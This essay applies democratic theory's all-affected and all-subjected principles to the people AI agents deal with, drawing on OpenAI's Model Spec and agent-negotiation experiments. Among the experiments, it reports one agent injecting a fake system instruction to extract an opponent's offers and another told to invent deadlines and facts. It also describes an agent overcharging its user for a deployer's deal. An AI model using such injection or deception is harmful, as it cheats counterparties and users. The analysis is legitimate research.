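# All-affected and all-subjected principles applied to the counterparties of AI agents

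## AI agents, their counterparties and the question of who has a say

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as sending messages, negotiating or buying, rather than only answering questions. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Much of what an agent does affects other people, for instance the stranger who receives its email or the owner of the car it is bidding for. An agent's counterparty is anyone other than its principal whom it contacts, negotiates with or transacts with.

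The law and the companies behind an AI agent set standing rules, called conduct norms, for how the agent may treat its counterparties. Counterparties may have voted for the legislators who made the law, but they had no comparable part in making the companies' rules. Since the 1970s, democratic theorists have worked on a similar question about states, asking when people outside a group may claim a say in its decisions. Two of their answers, the all-affected principle and the all-subjected principle, might also apply to AI agents.

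### An agent and the parties behind it

Definitions of "agent" vary. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, catalogued 30 widely used products and included only systems that met four conditions. A system had to do most of the work on its own, though it could still consult its principal on critical decisions. It had to pursue broad goals, which in practice meant making at least three calls to other programs without step-by-step instructions. It also needed write access to a computer, so that it could change things outside the conversation, and the ability to handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. For counterparties, the power to change things matters most. An agent's email can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's text, as Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law*, does damage only once a human interprets it and acts on it.

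An agent also has a developer, the company that trains the underlying model, and a deployer, the company or person that puts the model to work as an agent. One party can hold several of these roles. For example, a shop that sets up a sales agent on another company's model is both deployer and principal.

The word "agent" has a much older meaning in law, where it refers to a person who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Agency law covers the agent, the principal they act for and the third party they deal with, who corresponds to an AI agent's counterparty. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have focused on the user and the agent and neglected the third party. They also warn against conflating the two meanings of "agent", because software, unlike a human agent, cannot face financial or criminal penalties for misbehaving.

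Riedl and Desai add the deployer as a party with its own interests. In their example, a user wants an item for under $500, and the agent finds it at $450 from one seller and $425 from another. It buys at $450 because the deployer has a deal with that seller. They worry about the user, who overpays, but the seller who offered $425 also loses a sale, probably without knowing it. That seller may not count as a counterparty if the agent only read a price off a web page. An agent's norms therefore affect people beyond its counterparties.

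### How conduct norms reach an agent

AI agents acquire some of their norms through training. In the usual procedure, as Riedl and Desai describe it, a developer first trains the model on prompts paired with preferred responses, then adjusts it towards outputs that a second system, often trained on human judgements, rates highly. Developers have largely settled on training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai report a definition of honesty in which the user is the person the model must not mislead.

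Developers also write their norms down. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of 27 October 2025, sets out how the company intends its models to behave and contains a good deal about outsiders. OpenAI concedes in it that the models do not yet fully behave as described, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually aims up to three months ahead of what they currently do.

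The document ranks instructions in what OpenAI calls the chain of command. Root rules come first, and nobody outside OpenAI can override them. Below them come OpenAI's system rules, then the instructions of "developers", then those of users, and last a set of guidelines that even hints from context can override. (OpenAI's "developer" is a customer who builds on its models, and so usually a deployer in the sense given above.) A deployer passes its own norms to the agent by writing them into its instructions, which the model should follow unless a higher rule forbids it. Text that comes back from tools, such as a web page or the contents of an inbox, has no authority by default, and the model should treat any instruction in it as information. OpenAI's reason is security, because attackers hide commands in web pages. But a counterparty's reply to an agent's email would normally arrive by the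 same route, so the counterparty has no authority to instruct the agent and can only give it information.

Three of OpenAI's norms bear directly on people other than the principal.

- By default the model should not mislead users, deployers or third parties, whether by false statements or by withholding something material. This is a user-level default, so an explicit instruction from the deployer or the user can switch it off, although OpenAI notes that using the output to mislead others may break its usage policies.
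- The model should prefer ways of working that cause little disruption, to non-users as well as to the user. This is a root rule, but a soft one, which OpenAI wants the model to balance against finishing the task quickly and well.
- The model should keep private what its user or deployer has told it in private, and when in doubt should assume that the material is confidential. This too is a root rule.

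The honesty norm is the weakest of the three for a counterparty, because a seller's protection against lies depends partly on instructions from the buyer, who has a reason to want the agent to lie.

Law is the remaining source. OpenAI instructs its models to stay within applicable law, and the law also applies directly to the people and companies behind an agent, however the model was trained.

OpenAI reports that anyone on its staff may propose changes to the published norms and that a group drawn from several departments approves the changes. Members of the public can send in criticism, which the company credits for many changes, but they do not take part in the approval.

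### The boundary problem

A company that wanted to do better than that by putting its conduct norms to a vote would have to decide who votes. Democratic theorists call the question of who is entitled to take part in a democratic decision the boundary problem, and they call the group entitled to take part the demos. The philosopher Arrhenius argues in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that a fair voting method doesn't make a decision democratic unless the right group uses it. One of his examples is Stockholm's local referendum on congestion charges. Only people living in the city could vote, and many argued that suburban commuters should have had a vote too.

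A vote cannot settle who may vote, because someone must first decide who takes part in it. If only city residents decide whether commuters may vote, the commuters can object to being left out of that decision too. If commuters take part, somebody has already ruled in their favour. An earlier vote on who takes part in this one would have the same problem, and so would any vote before that.

The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost entirely neglected this problem. Arrhenius finds the same gap in Joseph Schumpeter's definition of democracy as a competition for the people's vote, which leaves open who the people are. Frederick Whelan concluded in a 1983 article that democracy cannot settle who belongs to the group, because it is a method for making decisions within a group that already exists. Dahl came to much the same view.

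One way to settle who has a say is to take existing memberships as given. States mostly do this, and it can go badly wrong. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, imagines the United States holding a referendum on where to test a nuclear weapon. The fallout would harm only Americans if the test took place in the Nevada desert, but the wind would carry it to Mexico if the test took place near the southern border. American voters choose the border by a large majority. If the existing electorate is the right one by definition, this decision is not undemocratic, even though Mexicans had no vote.

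A company that polled its customers on how its agents should treat strangers could end up with rules that favour customers at the strangers' expense, a milder version of what can happen when a state's electorate votes on rules for outsiders. If users voted to let agents bluff when bargaining, they would get lower prices at the sellers' expense, at least until they had something to sell themselves. The comparison with states is an inference, and it is weaker in one respect, because an electorate has some historical standing as a people, however arbitrary its borders. A company has customers, staff and shareholders, and it is hard to see why any of these groups should be the demos for rules about outsiders.

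Arrhenius does not accept the bleak conclusion. He separates democracy as a decision method, such as a referendum, from democracy as a normative ideal, such as an idea of how to distribute power fairly. Although a procedure cannot pick its own participants, we can use an ideal to work out who they ought to be, and then judge actual procedures by how close they come to it. This seems to stop the regress, but the choice of electorate now depends on an argument instead of a vote, and people who reject the argument will not feel bound by the electorate it supports.

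### Two candidate principles

The all-affected principle is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The all-subjected principle is that everyone subjected to a decision, by coercion or by claimed authority, should have a say in it.

The two principles can give different answers about the same person. Arrhenius mentions the nuclear plants that then stood on the Swedish coast opposite Copenhagen. Swedish rules on maintaining them did not legally bind anyone in Denmark, but an accident could have hurt people there. The Danes therefore had a claim to a say in those rules under the all-affected principle but not under the all-subjected principle. Theorists also disagree about which effects count, and about whether subjection requires force or only a claim to obedience.

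Most of this literature is about governments. Dahl's version of the all-affected principle gave people a right to participate in a government whose decisions affect them. In *The All-Affected Principle*, the introduction to a volume of essays, Fung and Gray (2024) report that most of their contributors apply it more widely, to companies, charities and even individuals. The all-subjected principle is harder to extend beyond governments. Fung and Gray trace it to attempts to justify a government's special power to command its subjects, and a company that instructs its own software is not obviously commanding anyone outside the company.

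### Four counterparties

Four invented cases will serve to test the principles.

A volunteer maintains a small piece of free software on which many companies rely. An AI agent acting for one of those companies emails the maintainer to report a fault and ask for a fix that week. The maintainer has never dealt with the company, owes it nothing and can delete the message. But reading it took a few minutes, and other agents send similar messages. The maintainer may not know that software wrote the email, since Staufer and colleagues found that most agents in their index do not disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they are AI. OpenAI's norm on disruption is the one that matters most to the maintainer.

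In the second case, a private seller advertises a used car for $9,000. A buyer has told an agent to go up to $8,500, and the agent opens at $7,000. When asked for its limit, the agent declines to give one, as it should under OpenAI's confidentiality norm. It is less clear whether the agent may claim that $7,500 is all the buyer has. OpenAI prefers a refusal to a lie, and allows a lie to protect confidential instructions only where someone has explicitly marked them as confidential. It wrote that rule for hidden instructions, not price limits. A buyer can also tell the agent to set aside its default against misleading third parties. The seller knows none of this and can walk away at any point.

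The third counterparty is a shopper who buys a washing machine through a shop's agent. The agent quotes a price and a delivery date, and the shopper accepts, which forms a contract between shopper and shop. Here the law can bind the shop as well as restrain its agent. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a 2026 paper on legal infrastructure for AI, sets out the ordinary rule for human agents. An agent's acts can bind the principal if the principal actually gave the agent authority, or if the principal's words or conduct led the third party reasonably to believe so, which the paper calls ostensible authority. Disputes over software have already arisen. Riedl and Desai cite an airline chatbot that authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed.

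The shopper and the car seller also have different positions in OpenAI's scheme. Someone typing to a shop's chatbot counts as a "user" and so has some authority over the model, though less than the shop, while the seller, who gets emails from somebody else's agent, has none. Both are counterparties because the agent they deal with acts for someone else.

The last case is a tenant looking for a flat in a city where every large landlord handles applications through an agent. The agents answer questions, ask for documents and choose who gets a viewing. The landlords are separate companies with separate instructions, but all the agents run on one developer's model. If that model tends to treat an irregular income as a reason to ask for more paperwork, the tenant meets the same demand from every large landlord. The tenant lacks exit, the ability to refuse to deal with an agent, or to deal with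 someone else, without giving up too much. The case exaggerates a real concentration. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index relied on just three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. The tenant's case assumes a single model, and it concerns letting software, whereas the index covers general-purpose agents.

### A say in the norms and the merits of the norms

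Who may claim a share in making these norms is a separate question from which norms are good. The agent that conceals its buyer's limit, for example, does what human buyers do. Few people think this wrong, and a panel made up entirely of car sellers might well vote to allow it. That would show that the norm is acceptable, but not that the company was entitled to set it without asking them. Conversely, a rule that every counterparty had helped to write could still be foolish, or unfair to someone who had no part in writing it.

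Having a say is also more than having one's interests considered, because a claim to participate is a moral claim to a share in making the decision. OpenAI asks its models to consider the likely preferences of third parties when they interpret an instruction. A model that did this well might treat the maintainer very considerately, but the maintainer would still have had no part in deciding what counts as considerate.

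Having a say is different from having redress after something goes wrong, though counterparties seem to have little of that either. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reports clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it studied, and finds that those people rarely had notice, standing or a way to challenge what the agent did. A complaints desk would help a tenant whose application an agent had mishandled, but the developer and the landlords would still decide what counts as mishandling.

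## What it means to be affected by a rule

A counterparty can argue for a say in an agent's conduct norms on the grounds that those norms affect them. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, traces this idea to Roman law. Fung and Gray attribute much of the all-affected principle's appeal to its simplicity. The principle gets complicated when someone has to list the people a decision affects.

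Before attacking the all-affected principle, Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, defines it as the claim that competent adults should have an equal right to take part in a decision if, and only if, it is likely to affect their interests significantly. The "only if" excludes people with nothing at stake, who could otherwise outvote those who have to live with the result. Lagerspetz also treats interests as narrower than preferences, and wants to leave out "nosy" preferences, such as a believer's distress at how the neighbours live. On that view, someone who hates the idea of software that bluffs but will never deal with an AI agent has no claim to take part.

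Lagerspetz also distinguishes the all-affected principle from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's test, under which a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a rational discussion. A developer could try to apply Habermas's test without consulting car sellers, by working out what they could accept, but the all-affected principle would require it to let them take part in the decision.

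### From actual to possible effects

Much of the later discussion starts from a 2007 article by the political theorist Robert Goodin, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. States group voters by territory, nationality or shared history, and Goodin thinks this makes sense chiefly because people who live near each other tend to have interlocking interests. But territory and history are only rough signs of interlocking interests, and plenty of interests interlock across borders, so Goodin makes the interests themselves the test of who should have a vote.

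Goodin argues that giving a vote to everyone whose interests a decision actually affects is circular. Whom the decision affects depends on the outcome, and the outcome depends on who votes, so we could identify the electorate only after it had voted. Lagerspetz illustrates this with a choice between two options, one of which would change only A's situation and the other only B's. Only the person whose situation changed would have had a right to vote, though most of us would say that both had something at stake from the start.

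Valentini builds that intuition into her definition in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy*. She counts people as affected if they have a stake in the choice between the alternatives, even if nothing changes. When a country votes to keep its tax system, nobody's taxes change, but everyone who would have fared differently under the rejected scheme had a stake in the vote. Under her definition, A and B both get a say, whichever option wins.

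One could instead include the people whom a decision will probably affect, but "probably" could refer to two different chances. The chance that a proposal passes depends on who votes on it, so a version that relied on that chance would also be circular. The chance that a proposal would affect a particular person if it passed is largely independent of who votes. A usable version would estimate how likely each option, if adopted, is to affect each person, and include everyone above some cut-off. Somebody has to choose the cut-off, and a low one would include huge numbers of people who face only a remote risk.

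Goodin prefers a version with no cut-off, which includes everyone whom any possible outcome of the decision could affect. This avoids the circularity, because we can list the possible outcomes before anyone votes, but it enlarges the demos. Considering who sets the agenda enlarges it further. Suppose a developer lets sellers choose between agents that may invent deadlines for everyone and agents that may invent them only for businesses. The sellers might have preferred a ban on invented deadlines, but whoever wrote the ballot has already ruled that out. So people also need a say over what goes on the ballot, and almost anyone could be affected by something that might have gone on it. Lagerspetz adds that any dollar or hour spent on one purpose could have gone to another, which gives everybody in the world a potential interest in how it is spent.

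Goodin concludes that, in principle, nearly everyone on earth ought to have a vote on nearly every decision, wherever it is made. He accepts this conclusion, though many people would take it as proof that something in the argument has gone wrong.

He also thinks that the extra voters would do no harm. If people vote only on their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random, and their votes will cancel out. Lagerspetz applies this to a case where 1,000 people have a stake and a million others do not, and objects that real voters also act on trivial interests, mistakes and old prejudices. I would add that even random votes would cancel out less exactly than the argument suggests.

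A million random votes produce a margin with a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, which equals the number of affected people. If all 1,000 affected people voted the same way, they would lose about one time in six. If they split 600 to 400, the majority among them would lose about two times in five.

Goodin concedes that a worldwide vote on everything is impractical and suggests looking for the best feasible approximation. Arrhenius treats democracy as an ideal for judging procedures and compares it with utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise well-being, which also has to rely on rules of thumb in practice. Lagerspetz replies that utilitarians at least have a single quantity to maximise, but nobody has a measure of how close an electorate comes to including everyone affected, so the impracticality of a worldwide vote doesn't show that a country should vote rather than a town.

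The same goes for a developer that polls its users because it cannot poll the world. Its users outnumber its staff, but they are mostly principals, and their votes could leave counterparties worse off than before. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, warns that including only some of the affected people can create a bias in their favour, and that it might be better to include none.

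Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, proposes a standard between actual and possible effects, under which the demos consists of everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and capacity to take. Hultin Rosenberg wrote it for states, but it applies fairly well to companies. A developer has the authority and capacity to change how its agents bargain but has neither for tax rates, so an interest in tax rates does not make someone part of the developer's demos.

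### An act and the norm behind it

A buyer's agent falsely tells a car seller that its offer expires at six o'clock. The seller believes it and accepts $150 less than they would have got by waiting another day. This act affects one seller and one buyer, but the norm that permits false deadlines affects many more people.

A rule that lets AI agents lie about deadlines can affect people who are never lied to. Once car sellers learn that buyers' agents invent deadlines, they stop believing in deadlines, and a buyer who really does have to leave town that evening loses the car. Sellers may also raise their asking prices to leave room for the bluff, which makes honest buyers pay more too.

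An act and the norm that governs it can also affect the same person differently. The seller who loses $150 this week may buy a car next month through an agent that bluffs just as well, and come out even. The maintainer, by contrast, loses only a few minutes to a single fault report, which is hardly worth complaining about, but forty a month at five minutes each would take more than three hours, and a norm on disruption could change that.

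A developer writes an agent's norms before the agent has met anyone, so the developer can't ask the seller in advance about the six o'clock deadline, but it can ask sellers in general about deadlines. Goodin makes a related point about neighbours and governments in his chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024). He argues that those who deal with one another often do better to settle standing rules than to bargain afresh each time. The argument seems, if anything, stronger for agents, because one norm governs so many encounters and nobody could hold a consultation during each one.

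### False deadlines in a city of a million

Some invented figures show how much the versions of the principle differ. In a city of 1,000,000 people, 2% of residents, or 20,000 counterparties, negotiate with somebody else's AI agent in a given year. The developer is considering a norm that permits false deadlines, which would cost each counterparty $150 on average. The total cost would be $3 million, or an expected $3 per resident.

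If the people actually affected should have a say, the 20,000 have a claim, but nobody can list them in January. Their claim would also depend on how they voted. If the sellers voted the norm down, none of them would lose anything, so they would never have been entitled to vote. Valentini's definition avoids this contradiction, because a seller who keeps $150 when the norm fails had a stake in its failure, but it doesn't make it possible to list the sellers in January.

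When effects are only probable, who counts as affected depends on the cut-off. If every resident runs the same 2% risk and the cut-off is "more likely than not", nobody has a claim, and the developer may cost the city $3 million without consulting anyone. The result also depends on how long the norm lasts. With a fresh 2% risk each year, a resident's chance of meeting an agent at least once passes 50% in the 35th year. The same cut-off would therefore include nobody if the norm lasted one year and everybody if it lasted 35.

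Real risks would be uneven. Suppose that 10,000 of the counterparties are dealers who are sure to meet an agent every year. The other 10,000 come unpredictably from the remaining 990,000 residents, who each have a chance of about 1% of meeting one. The "more likely than not" rule now includes the dealers and leaves out everyone else, although everyone else bears half the loss.

If possible effects count, all 1,000,000 residents are affected, since anyone might put a bicycle up for sale. So are people elsewhere who might sell to the city's buyers, and the buyers themselves, who gain roughly what the sellers lose. Under Hultin Rosenberg's proposal, it is less clear who is affected. The developer can foresee that about 20,000 people will lose money, and can identify the dealers individually in advance. I think asking whether a resident with a 1% risk counts as affected by a foreseeable consequence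 raises the same question about the cut-off as before.

All of this leaves out how significant the effect is. Valentini thinks that only important interests give rise to a claim. In her example, a town council closes a street for the weekend and adds a few hundred metres to her walk, which affects her but gives her no right to a vote. An expected loss of $3 is similarly minor. A loss of $150 is more serious, though many sellers would not be much troubled by it. Gould (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights*, has a stricter requirement of serious effects on people's ability to fulfil their basic human rights, which almost no car seller would meet.

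If the threshold for significance is high enough, a norm can cost a city's residents $3 million in total without giving any one of them a claim to a say in it. Significance could instead be judged by the total loss. A large total would be a sensible reason to regulate false deadlines, but it isn't obviously a reason to give any particular seller a vote, because the all-affected principle is based on how a decision affects each person.

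### Nozick's suitors

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought the all-affected principle was absurd however one measured the effects. *The Boundaries of Democracy* (Beckman 2023) retells his example. Four men have proposed to a woman, and her decision about which of them, if any, to marry will affect each of them deeply. If everyone affected should have a say, the five of them should presumably decide together. Nozick thought this was wrong because people own themselves, so the choice is hers and she may exclude the men from it.

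Defenders of the principle mostly agree with Nozick about the woman but deny that the case refutes the principle. Valentini replies that marriage belongs to an area of personal freedom that the law ought to protect, and that the principle covers only decisions that are in principle open to a democratic vote. Beckman reports that David Owen draws a similar limit by confining the principle to matters of public morality. Goodin came to base the limit on a separate principle. In his 2024 chapter, the all-affected principle determines who votes on the things we ought to vote on, and the principle of limited government marks out a private realm.

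Beckman doubts that defenders can help themselves to this limit. Which decisions count as private matters immensely to everybody. By the logic of the all-affected principle, everybody should therefore take part in drawing the line between private and public, and nobody can put marriage on the private side before that vote. (His own explanation is that the woman claims no authority over the suitors.)

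The rejoinder shows less than it seems to. Even if everyone may take part in drawing the line, the four men, like everyone else, get a say in the law of marriage but not in this woman's choice. Valentini should worry instead that voters might decide to give the woman's choice to a committee. Valentini can answer that equal respect for persons rules some things out whatever the voters want, as it rules out slavery. Someone who accepts rights of that kind can keep the exemption, while someone who thinks every right depends on a democratic decision will side with Beckman.

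Valentini has since become more sceptical. In *Who Should Decide* (2024) she argues that the exemption doesn't rescue the principle, using the example of a university department hiring a lecturer. The candidates have more at stake than anyone, but it would be absurd to let them vote. Even after we exclude them, a vote of the whole department, a small committee and a committee with outside experts all seem acceptable, though only the first looks like an application of the all-affected principle. She concludes that who should have a say depends on the purpose of the practice and the circumstances, and that the principle at best happens to match the result. She thinks it works better as a guide to whose interests a decision-maker should consider, though even there a hiring committee owes the candidates little beyond fair and professional treatment.

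### Turning down a seller

A buyer who declines to pay $9,000 for a used car is much like the woman in Nozick's example who declines a marriage proposal. The money belongs to the buyer, and the seller's disappointment creates no right to it. The severity of the loss doesn't seem to matter either. *Rights Theory* (2016), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, adapts the example so that the rejected man, Steve, dies miserable and alone, and the couple still owe him no compensation. If Steve has no claim, then a seller who has to advertise the car for another week surely has none either.

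The comparison with rejecting a suitor is weaker for other trades. A person may reject a suitor for any reason, but many countries forbid landlords to reject tenants because of race. Voters and legislatures already treat many commercial refusals as open to public decision, which puts those refusals outside Valentini's exemption, or at least closer to its boundary.

The buyer's freedom to walk away covers refusing to pay a price. Inventing a deadline so that the seller will accept less is not a refusal, and that freedom does not obviously cover it. The woman in Nozick's example may turn down all four men, but if she invented a fifth suitor to get a better ring out of one of them, he would have a complaint about the lie, which her freedom to choose a husband doesn't justify.

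Setting a rule for millions of refusals is a different case. A dating company, for example, might decide that its agents, which screen suitors for a million women, will turn away every man below a certain income. Each woman is free to choose her own husband, but the company isn't choosing a husband, so it would be odd for it to claim that freedom, especially if the women never noticed the rule. If each woman had set the rule herself, the men would face a million private decisions, and the exemption would cover all of those decisions.

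But the writer of a popular book of dating advice may also influence a million refusals, and nobody thinks the rejected men should have had a vote on the manuscript. Readers can ignore a book, however, whereas an agent follows its norm unless somebody changes it. So it seems to matter whether the principal knows about the norm and can alter it. Users can switch off OpenAI's default against misleading third parties, which leaves part of the decision with them, while its root rule on disruption leaves the decision with OpenAI. This extension is an inference, since none of the writers on the suitors discusses norms of this kind. If it is right, a principal's freedom to refuse protects a developer's norm only to the extent that the norm lets the principal decide whether to refuse. The developer may still appeal to its own freedom to design its product, but a business has much less of a private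 realm than a person choosing whom to marry.

### Influence in proportion to stakes

Anyone may become a counterparty, so if the all-affected principle gave equal votes to everyone who might be affected, critics could fairly complain that it gives practically everyone a say in every agent's norms and is useless for deciding who should be consulted. But influence can vary with what people have at stake. Valentini takes this idea from Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, who argue that democracy requires power in proportion to stakes, with equal votes only when stakes are equal. A resident who might one day sell a bicycle would then have a very small say.

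Tännsjö suggests measuring a person's stake as the largest difference in value, for that person, between the possible outcomes of the decision. In the city, a dealer who is certain to meet an agent stands to lose $150, and an ordinary resident with a 1% risk stands to lose about $1.50 in expectation. With equal votes, the dealers have 1% of the votes and bear half of the loss. With votes weighted by expected loss, each dealer counts for about 99 ordinary residents, and the dealers as a group have half of the influence. (Multiplying by the risk is an addition to Tännsjö's measure, which by itself would give every possible seller the same $150 stake.)

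But the buyers gain roughly what the sellers lose, so by the same measure they have $3 million at stake on the other side. If everyone voted for their own financial interest, the weighted vote would be close to a tie. On this view, weighting gives each person the right amount of influence, but it doesn't assure the sellers that the norm will change. The result would depend on smaller costs, such as sales that fall through because nobody believes a deadline any more, or on people who vote against lying even when they profit from it.

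Someone must also estimate the stakes, and people will disagree about them for the same reasons that they disagree about the norm. Valentini replies that equal votes also depend on a judgement about stakes, if they are fair only where stakes are roughly equal. She adds that some judgements are hard to dispute, such as that Bangladesh has more to lose from climate change than Britain does. The city is an easy case because its losses are in dollars. Comparing a dealer's $150 with a maintainer's lost evening would be harder, and a developer that made the comparison itself could easily favour its customers. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) discusses how weighting votes by stakes should work.

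Gould objects instead that decisions affect people unequally, so the set of voters and their weights would have to change with every decision, and people would lose their standing as equal members of one body. She accepts graded influence for outsiders, which could range from a hearing to a full vote, but not for members. Counterparties are not members of such a body, so her objection has little force against weighting their influence over an agent's norms.

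### The four counterparties as affected parties

The tenant has the strongest claim. People looking for a flat in the city are easy to identify and nearly certain to encounter the norm that treats an irregular income as a reason for more paperwork, and a home is an important interest by any standard. The tenant could plausibly meet even Gould's demanding test. A company with thousands of flats can't credibly compare choosing a tenant to choosing a husband, as a landlord letting a spare bedroom might, and the norm here comes from the developer's model anyway.

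The model's tendency may be an accident of training, in which case there was no decision for the tenant to take part in. Under Valentini's definition, however, a developer that knows about the tendency can either leave it alone or correct it, and the tenant has a stake in that choice.

The maintainer's claim depends on looking at the norm instead of the act. One email has no significant effect, but a norm that lets every company's agents write to every maintainer might have a large one. That effect would fall on a small group whom the developer could foresee and even name, since the maintainers of widely used software are publicly listed. Their claim easily satisfies the probable version. OpenAI, at least, also keeps control of this norm as a root rule, so no principal's private freedom blocks the claim.

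Almost everybody buys from shops, so if shops' agents become common, the norms for these agents will probably affect more or less the whole adult population. Within one country that group is close to the electorate, so the legislature might seem the natural body to set the norms. But a developer's norms apply in many countries at once, and an American developer's rules for sales agents affect shoppers in Norway who have no vote in America. A shopper who accepts a contract still has a claim to a say in the norms. Acceptance is some evidence that the effect was good, but a person who got a good bargain may still have had a stake in the rules that produced it.

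The car seller has the weakest claim of the four. The seller has no say in the buyer's refusal to pay more than $8,500, for the same reason that the suitors have no say in the woman's choice. The seller does have a claim to a say in the norm on false statements about the buyer's limit, but it is small. A private seller might sell a car once in several years, and will probably buy another soon afterwards, perhaps through an agent that is also allowed to bluff. A used-car dealer, however, meets these agents every week. A dealer who buys stock from an owner with an agent is the counterparty again, and can use agents too, but whether they recover the money lost to the other side's bluffs depends on who has the better agent.

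## How far conduct norms change outcomes for counterparties

In the city example, a norm that permits false deadlines cost each seller $150, but nobody had measured that figure. Since 2025, researchers have had large numbers of AI agents bargain and trade with one another, which provides some evidence of how much an agent's instructions affect its counterparties.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition between agents instructed by volunteers. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that haggle over cars, electronics and houses. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated market in which customers' agents order from businesses' agents. In *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026), agents traded the real belongings of Anthropic employees. AI agents represented both sides in all four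 studies, and actual people gained or lost something only in *Project Deal*.

A study measures the effect of norms only if it changes an agent's instructions and keeps the model the same. Swapping models mainly changes how well the agent bargains, though it may also change the trained norms.

| Study | What differed between agents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Instructions only | 180,098 negotiations |
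| Zhu and colleagues | Model and buyer's budget | 81 pairings of models, on 50 products at 5 budgets |
| Bansal and colleagues | Model, search results and sellers' advertising | Up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with 5 runs of each experiment |
| Anthropic | Model, at random; participants also chose their own instructions | 782 deals in 4 parallel markets |

### The same model with different instructions

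Vaccaro and colleagues ran every agent on one small model, GPT-4o-mini. In the first round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, a job contract and a rental contract. Each agent met every other agent in both roles, so none could do well just by drawing weak opponents. Each agent followed the same instructions through hundreds of negotiations, so its average results reflect a norm rather than a single act.

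The instructions made a large difference. In negotiations over the chair, the least successful agent averaged $9.80 and the most successful $49.13. Some agents reached a deal in 40% of their chair negotiations and others in 86%. The dollar averages include failed negotiations, so an agent with a low average may have conceded too much, which benefits its counterparties, or may have repeatedly failed to reach a deal, which leaves them with nothing.

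To find out which kinds of instructions mattered, the researchers had a stronger model score each set from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). In the chair negotiations that ended in a deal, agents with the most dominant instructions took about $8 more from the other side than agents with the least dominant, when an average deal was worth about $40 to each side. In the table negotiations, dominance made no measurable difference, but agents with the warmest instructions took about $12 less than those with the coldest, when the average was about $50. A counterparty who reaches a deal might therefore lose a fifth or a quarter of their gain to the harshest instructions.

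Counterparties lost more from failed negotiations than from bad prices. For the table, the researchers' regression puts the chance of a deal at about 43% with the coldest instructions and 85% with the warmest, with dominance in the middle of its range. After accounting for price as well, a counterparty could expect to gain about $18 from facing the coldest agent and $45 from facing the warmest. The calculation is rough and stretches the regression to the ends of its scale, but most of the gap comes from negotiations that ended without a deal.

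In the rental negotiations, the agents' agreement rates ranged from 39% to 87%. Failing to agree would most harm someone like the tenant, who negotiates with the same model at every large landlord.

However, the volunteers wrote their own instructions, and nobody assigned warmth at random. Someone who took the trouble to write about empathy may have written better instructions in other ways too. Warmth and dominance together also account for only about 0.2% of the variation in what agents gained across negotiations over the table or the chair. The competition is fairly strong evidence that whole sets of instructions change outcomes, but much weaker evidence that a developer could produce the same change by adding a rule about warmth.

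Two of the agents had instructions closer to the norms a counterparty might object to. One, "The Art of the Deal", was told to lie about deadlines, make up facts and exaggerate the competition. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to gain much for itself. This is mildly reassuring for counterparties, but the same instructions also called for threats and personal jabs, so the other agents may have been reacting to the rudeness rather than the lies. A polite agent that told one lie about a deadline might do much better.

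The other, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponent what looked like a system instruction, asking it to list its offers from first to last and promising that the answers would stay hidden. It then held out for the terms its opponent had revealed. It was among the best in the competition at taking value, but ranked in the bottom 12% for the other side's satisfaction. A human seller would be much less likely to fall for this trick, so people who send an agent to bargain for them may need protection that they would not need in person.

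The satisfaction scores should be read with care because they came from AI agents, not people. In a separate check on 228 sets of ratings, Vaccaro and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between a model's ratings and those of human negotiators. But the agents rated nearly all encounters that ended in a deal alike, so the scores mostly reflect whether there was a deal. They don't measure how much a person would mind finding out that a deadline was false. The researchers also had people bargain against the agents, but judged the 1,550 negotiations they had collected by their first report too few for a reliable ranking.

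An agent could get a good result for its principal without harming the counterparty. The overall winner prepared methodically before each negotiation, and it scored near the top both for its own gains and for the other side's satisfaction. Contracts with several terms make this possible because each side can give way on what matters less to it. Even so, the 157 people who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant, on average, after seeing their first-round results. The researchers suspect that competitive pressure caused the change. If that is right, principals who choose their own agents' norms may move towards harsh ones even where harshness doesn't improve their results.

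By contrast, an Anthropic experiment seems to show that instructions to bargain aggressively had little effect on prices. In December 2025, Claude, the company's model, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then traded without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals the employees carried out in person, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in the interview. Buyers who had asked for it paid 56 cents more than other buyers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

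Anthropic remarks that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, though it adds that this finding is not conclusive. The data look too thin to support even that tentative claim. The company reports a p-value of 0.778 for aggressive buyers, which implies a margin of error of almost $4 in either direction. Aggressive instructions could have saved buyers $3 an item at the sellers' expense, more than the $2.45 that the stronger model saved them, and the experiment might well have missed it.

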